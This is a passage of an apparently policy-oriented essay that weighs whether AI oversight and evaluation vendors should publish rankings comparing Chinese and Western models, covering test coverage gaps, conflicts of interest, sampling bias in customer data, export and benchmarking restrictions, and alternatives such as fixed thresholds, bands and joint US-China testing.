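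On ARC Prize's own list, the best Chinese result on ARC-AGI-2 is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017's 78.1%, which implies a lag of roughly six to eight months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads most other lists of Chinese models, has no entry, although Moonshot launched it on 23 October. If it had scored 87%, for example, it would fall between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and the Chinese lag would be about four and a half to six months. It might also have scored below DeepSeek's model, which would leave the estimate unchanged. ARC-AGI-3 has even fewer Chinese results, with scores only for DeepSeek's two V4.1 Flash versions, so DeepSeek's 5.8% is weak evidence of what other Chinese developers can do.

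Leaving out tests can mislead as much as leaving out models. If an evaluator can't safely send private questions to a Chinese developer, it may score that developer's model on public tests alone. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by longer on private tests than on public ones, so skipping the private tests would probably make the Chinese lag look shorter. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the evaluator leaves out the whole model or only the private tests.

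Evaluators can correct much of this by listing beside each ranking the leading models they didn't test, with the date and the reason. METR already names some of the recent models it has skipped, and ARC Prize promises to explain any missing effort level, but neither routinely gives a reason for each absent model. Until they do, a heading such as "best Chinese model tested" is more accurate than "best Chinese model".

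## Should a firm that sells oversight refuse to rank?

An oversight vendor has good reasons not to rank models using its customers' data, and not to rank developers whose money or cooperation it depends on. It has much weaker reasons to refuse every comparison between Chinese and Western models. No vendor appears to have published such a refusal, so the case for one has to be inferred from vendors' customers, contracts and access, which are fairly well documented.

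### Money and access

Apollo Research shows how closely a vendor can work with the companies it might rank. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on trials, and its home page displays praise from an OpenAI co-founder and from OpenAI's chief scientist. It is also shifting from attacking developers' monitoring systems from outside to embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff get lasting, deep access inside a developer.

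That access depends on the developer. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and named METR as an example of a suitable team. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had since begun work. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI made the same commitment, but the evaluators don't seem to have received everything an employee would, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A vendor that embarrassed a developer with a low ranking might get less access. That is a guess about how developers would react, but a vendor could reasonably be cautious anyway.

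Unequal access could also bias a ranking against the vendor's own partners. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each have 20 serious flaws. If the vendor works inside the American company and finds 60% of its model's flaws, but tests the Chinese model from outside and finds 20%, it will report 12 flaws in the American model and four in the Chinese one. For tests that require looking inside a finished model, the vendor has better access to open-weight Chinese models, since anyone can examine their parameters.

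Vendors may also be biased, because a company that sells monitoring gains customers when people believe that models misbehave, whichever country the models come from.

The best reply is that evaluators already have ways to manage conflicts of interest and still publish. ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs, but it discloses them and gives donors no power to delay a result. It publishes within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of the end of testing. These rules deal with money better than with access, because a developer that can decline to renew a pilot can put pressure on an evaluator without delaying a result. Still, they show that a vendor could recuse itself from rankings that include a particular client.

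A vendor that depends on Anthropic has as much of a conflict of interest when it ranks Claude against GPT as when it ranks Claude against Kimi. That conflict can justify refusing to rank clients' models against any others, but it can't explain a policy that applies only to models from rival countries. Refusing to rank also doesn't remove the conflict, because the vendor still publishes reports on its clients' models one at a time and could soften those.

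### Data from customers

A monitoring company sees only what its customers do. Apollo's Watcher covers trillions of tokens a month, from engineering teams at fast-growing software companies and multinationals. Those teams choose their own models and tasks, so the data are not a fair sample.

More data would not help. In the earlier example, two agents with the same underlying failure rates misbehaved in 4.2% and 1.8% of their sessions because their customers gave them different jobs. With a million sessions for each, the 2.4-point gap would be about 100 times its standard error, so the vendor's result would have almost no random error but would still be wrong.

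The vendor could correct for this by calculating what each agent's rate would be on the same mix of easy and hard sessions. With equal shares of each, both agents have a rate of 3%. But the vendor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how the session went. If it labels long or messy sessions as hard, a weak agent that makes easy jobs long or messy will get credit for attempting hard ones.

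The vendor may not know which model it is monitoring. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), an analyst at a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A customer's agent may run on one of these under a new name. If it misbehaves, the cause could be Alibaba's training or someone's later changes.

This argument against ranking from customer data is strong, and most of the facts behind it are documented. But it rules out only one source, since a vendor can still run its own tests.

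### Sanctions, licences and terms of service

Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, which complicates working with the company much more than testing its models. American exporters generally need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology that the export rules cover, so a vendor would need legal advice before selling Z.ai an audit or sending it technical findings. Downloading Z.ai's published weights sends the company nothing. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has evaluated GLM-5.2, and Apollo has studied GLM-5.3.

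Chinese data law has a similarly limited effect. It restricts sending personal data, and data the state considers important, out of the country. That could stop a vendor from pooling Chinese customers' logs with Western ones, but it would hardly matter for a test the vendor wrote itself and ran outside China on downloaded weights.

Chinese models may become harder to access. In November, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of these models. They found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. An evaluator is unlikely to count as a large commercial user, but the inference providers it rents models from may.

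Contracts can also restrict what a tester publishes, a precedent set by database companies. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Such restrictions, known as "DeWitt clauses", still exist. In a Google forum post titled *DeWitt Clause*, a user writes that customers of Google's Spanner database may run benchmarks but, on the user's reading of the terms, need Google's written consent to publish them.

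Some AI companies have comparable terms. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, the inference provider Fireworks AI bans competitive benchmarking. The site's page on the *Cerebras Terms of Service* describes a similar ban at another provider, and *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* covers Luma AI, which makes video generators.

| Company | What it sells | Restriction in its terms |
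|---|---|---|
| Google | Spanner database | No publishing of benchmarks without written consent |
| Fireworks AI | Access to models on its own machines | No competitive benchmarking |
| Cerebras | Access to models on its own chips | No using the service to benchmark Cerebras |
| Luma AI | Video generation | No publishing of benchmarks |
| xAI | Grok models | No building of competing models, no distillation |

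The entries for AI companies come from summaries and excerpts by ConductAtlas, which says it does not judge whether the clauses are enforceable. The clauses restrict different things. xAI's clause targets people who want to copy Grok, which is different from measuring its ability. The clauses at Fireworks AI and Cerebras may be aimed at customers who compare hosts' speed and price. A cautious lawyer could still read them as covering an evaluator who rents a Chinese open-weight model from either company to test it, even if the model's own licence allows testing.

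Requiring the seller's consent to publish evaluations would bias the published results. Suppose five evaluators test a model whose true score is 60 and get 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66. If the seller approves only results above 60, readers see an average of 64.5.

These terms are a reason to choose a different host, and an evaluator can run open-weight models itself. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena publish scores for the leading American and Chinese models, including closed ones, so contracts have not prevented international rankings. Terms sometimes protect evaluators too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid Anthropic to train its models on what commercial customers send, although this protects evaluators less than a promise to delete the data would.

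### What people do with the number

An oversight vendor might also stay out because its ranking would feed a political argument. People in that argument do use gap estimates, and they draw opposite conclusions from similar figures:

| Who | US lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Six to nine months | "every month counts" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Rarely more than six to 12 months | The lead limits how far the US can slow down |
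| ChinaTalk | Six to seven months, perhaps two more | The US can probably slow down on its own |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Far shorter than the many years of slowdown needed | The US needs a deal with China |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the passage of Amodei's second essay that contains his figure. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible lead.

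The essay in the third row, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, makes the most detailed use of the figure. It starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months and suggests adding about two, because American companies wait longer to release new models. It then estimates how much of China's progress comes from following American work through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data, published research and leaks. A think tank's calculation from the two sides' computing power implies that China should be about 13 months behind, and that distillation makes up roughly half of that gap. If so, slower American progress would slow the Chinese as well. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would also lose about six months of newer models to learn from.

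A test score can't confirm or refute that reasoning, because it measures the size of the gap, not its cause. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also thinks the US has room to slow down, but mainly because it has about nine times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk's source finds a ratio of 16, but it compares the leading laboratories rather than the countries. These two ratios are easy to confuse, as are estimates of the gap in months.

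Small errors in estimating the gap can matter when a policy depends directly on it. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-week delay would use up 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one. Two well-known indexes gave lags for Kimi K3 that were almost four months apart, nearly three times the length of the delay. A vendor would be right to worry that readers will take a point estimate more seriously than it deserves.

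Some policies don't depend on the size of the gap, since both a narrowing gap and a comfortable lead have been used to justify export controls. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, when DeepSeek seemed to have nearly caught up, Amodei argued that its releases made export controls even more important. In a later paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic started from a substantial American lead in computing power and argued against making it easier for China to catch up.

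Estimates of the American lead also reach Congress quickly. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* describes a committee report on DeepSeek that put the lead closer to three months than to the often-cited 18 months. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's estimate of seven months in testimony that urged Congress to act against Chinese acquisition of American AI. That estimate was an average over three years, with a range of four to 14 months.

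Qian's account suggests that a vendor's refusal to publish a ranking would have little effect on Washington's fears about Chinese AI. Qian points out that Chinese models have trailed in evaluations for the past year, yet people in Washington still say that China is catching up or winning. In Qian's view, the worry is mostly psychological and rests largely on things that test scores don't measure. People who wanted a figure would cite Epoch AI or a committee report instead.

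Oversight vendors have a financial stake in how the comparison comes out, which may be the best political reason for restraint. Two of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation are testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, so such a law would bring vendors more work. People who believe the US has a long lead find it easier to support slowing down and adding checks, so a vendor that reported a long lead would be helping its own business. There is no evidence that any vendor has skewed a result for this reason, but readers should know about this conflict of interest.

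### What silence leaves to others

American companies are already using Chinese models without waiting for vendors to decide whether to rank them. The House committees began their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They later added DoorDash. Their November report found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading models, and that much of this use was hard to track.

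Companies compare models internally, and the committees reviewed some of the records, but the public doesn't see them. Public comparisons often come from people with a stake in the result. In the report's foreword, the chairmen rely on an unnamed American developer, presumably a competitor of Zhipu, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking.

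Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview five months earlier, so even if the developer is right, the lag in this skill was about five months instead of six. If the model was GLM-5.3, Barry used Epoch AI's data to estimate its lag at six to seven months. The chairmen's better argument is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by their account, strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, which would be a serious problem whatever the lag.

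Developers could check one another. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested each other's public models in a pilot exercise and published their findings in August 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again earlier in 2026. Governments are no more neutral than developers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns, and that China called the accusation groundless.

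The best defence of abstaining is that other independent evaluators exist. If Apollo never ranks models for general ability, readers lose very little, because they can turn to Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or Arena. They would lose more if Apollo published nothing in its own specialty. Few organisations can measure whether an agent hides what it is doing or how often a monitor catches it, and a company that wants to run a Chinese model as a coding agent needs to know. A vendor therefore has the strongest duty to publish where it has the most expertise, although its commercial interests are also greatest there.

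### Between a league table and silence

A vendor can report on one model at a time against a fixed threshold. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly recommends that risk assessments consider what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are. In the July test, Kimi K3 completed one of ten attacks on a simulated company network. It would meet a threshold of one success in ten attempts and miss a threshold of five, however the American models performed. This approach suits safety questions because the existence of a more capable attacker doesn't reduce the harm to a hospital under attack.

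The vendor has to fix the threshold before it sees any results, or it can choose which models pass. It also needs to run enough attempts per model. A model with a true success rate of 50% will get fewer than five successes in ten attempts about 38% of the time. Readers can still use the reports to make their own ranking, which will be misleading unless the test conditions were the same.

Grouping closely matched models into broad bands instead of ranking them avoids false precision. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) uses bands to compare whole countries. Its scorecard places hardware, models, energy and other fields on a scale from American to Chinese advantage, based on its authors' judgement. The bank states that the report uses only public material and nothing from its private testing of Mythos. An oversight vendor with private access to one developer's models could also limit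 its comparisons to public material.

If a vendor sorts models into bands instead of ranking them, measurement error can still put a model near an edge in the wrong band. CAISI's scores for models had a margin of error of 28 points. If that is a 95% margin, a model whose true score is 10 points below an edge will land in the higher band about a quarter of the time. The vendor should publish the score and its margin beside the band, and avoid bands that separate models it can't tell apart.

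A vendor could also publish its test method and let others produce the scores. ARC Prize releases its testing software, reports results from two kinds of harness separately and shows recordings of its interactive tests. A vendor could do the same without publishing a ranking. But if it also published the questions, developers could train on them. If it left all the testing to others, the developers would probably do most of it and report what suited them. It would be better to publish the harness and scoring rules, keep the questions private and name the independent groups that hold them.

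A vendor could rank only the models it has tested under equal access. This is the most defensible form of ranking, but it would leave out Chinese companies if equal access meant having evaluators embedded in the laboratory. Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, and a 2026 framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. A comparison based on embedded evaluation would therefore include only American companies.

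A vendor can get equal access to Chinese and Western models in two other ways. It can test every model as an ordinary paying customer, with the public filters on, and rank the products people can buy. Or it can download open-weight models from both groups and study their internals, which leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini. The first option is more useful for a monitoring company because its customers use the products in that form.

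Joint testing by US and Chinese institutes would remove the suspicion that one side had chosen the tests. Recent diplomacy has made this slightly more feasible. In September, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models, among other things (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

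The results of US-China talks so far concern other matters. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said after the leaders' meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents but not technological cooperation. One of them, Paul Triolo, suggested that existing safety institutions could provide the system's technical staff.

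A joint ranking of frontier models is unlikely while each government accuses or suspects the other's companies. A smaller exercise would need much less trust. Institutes in both countries could download the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one Western, run the same published protocol separately and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal private questions or ask a company for access. If the scores disagreed, the institutes would learn how much of a published gap comes from the tester. They could then look for the cause in the harness, prompts or hosting before anyone applied the method to Claude or Kimi.
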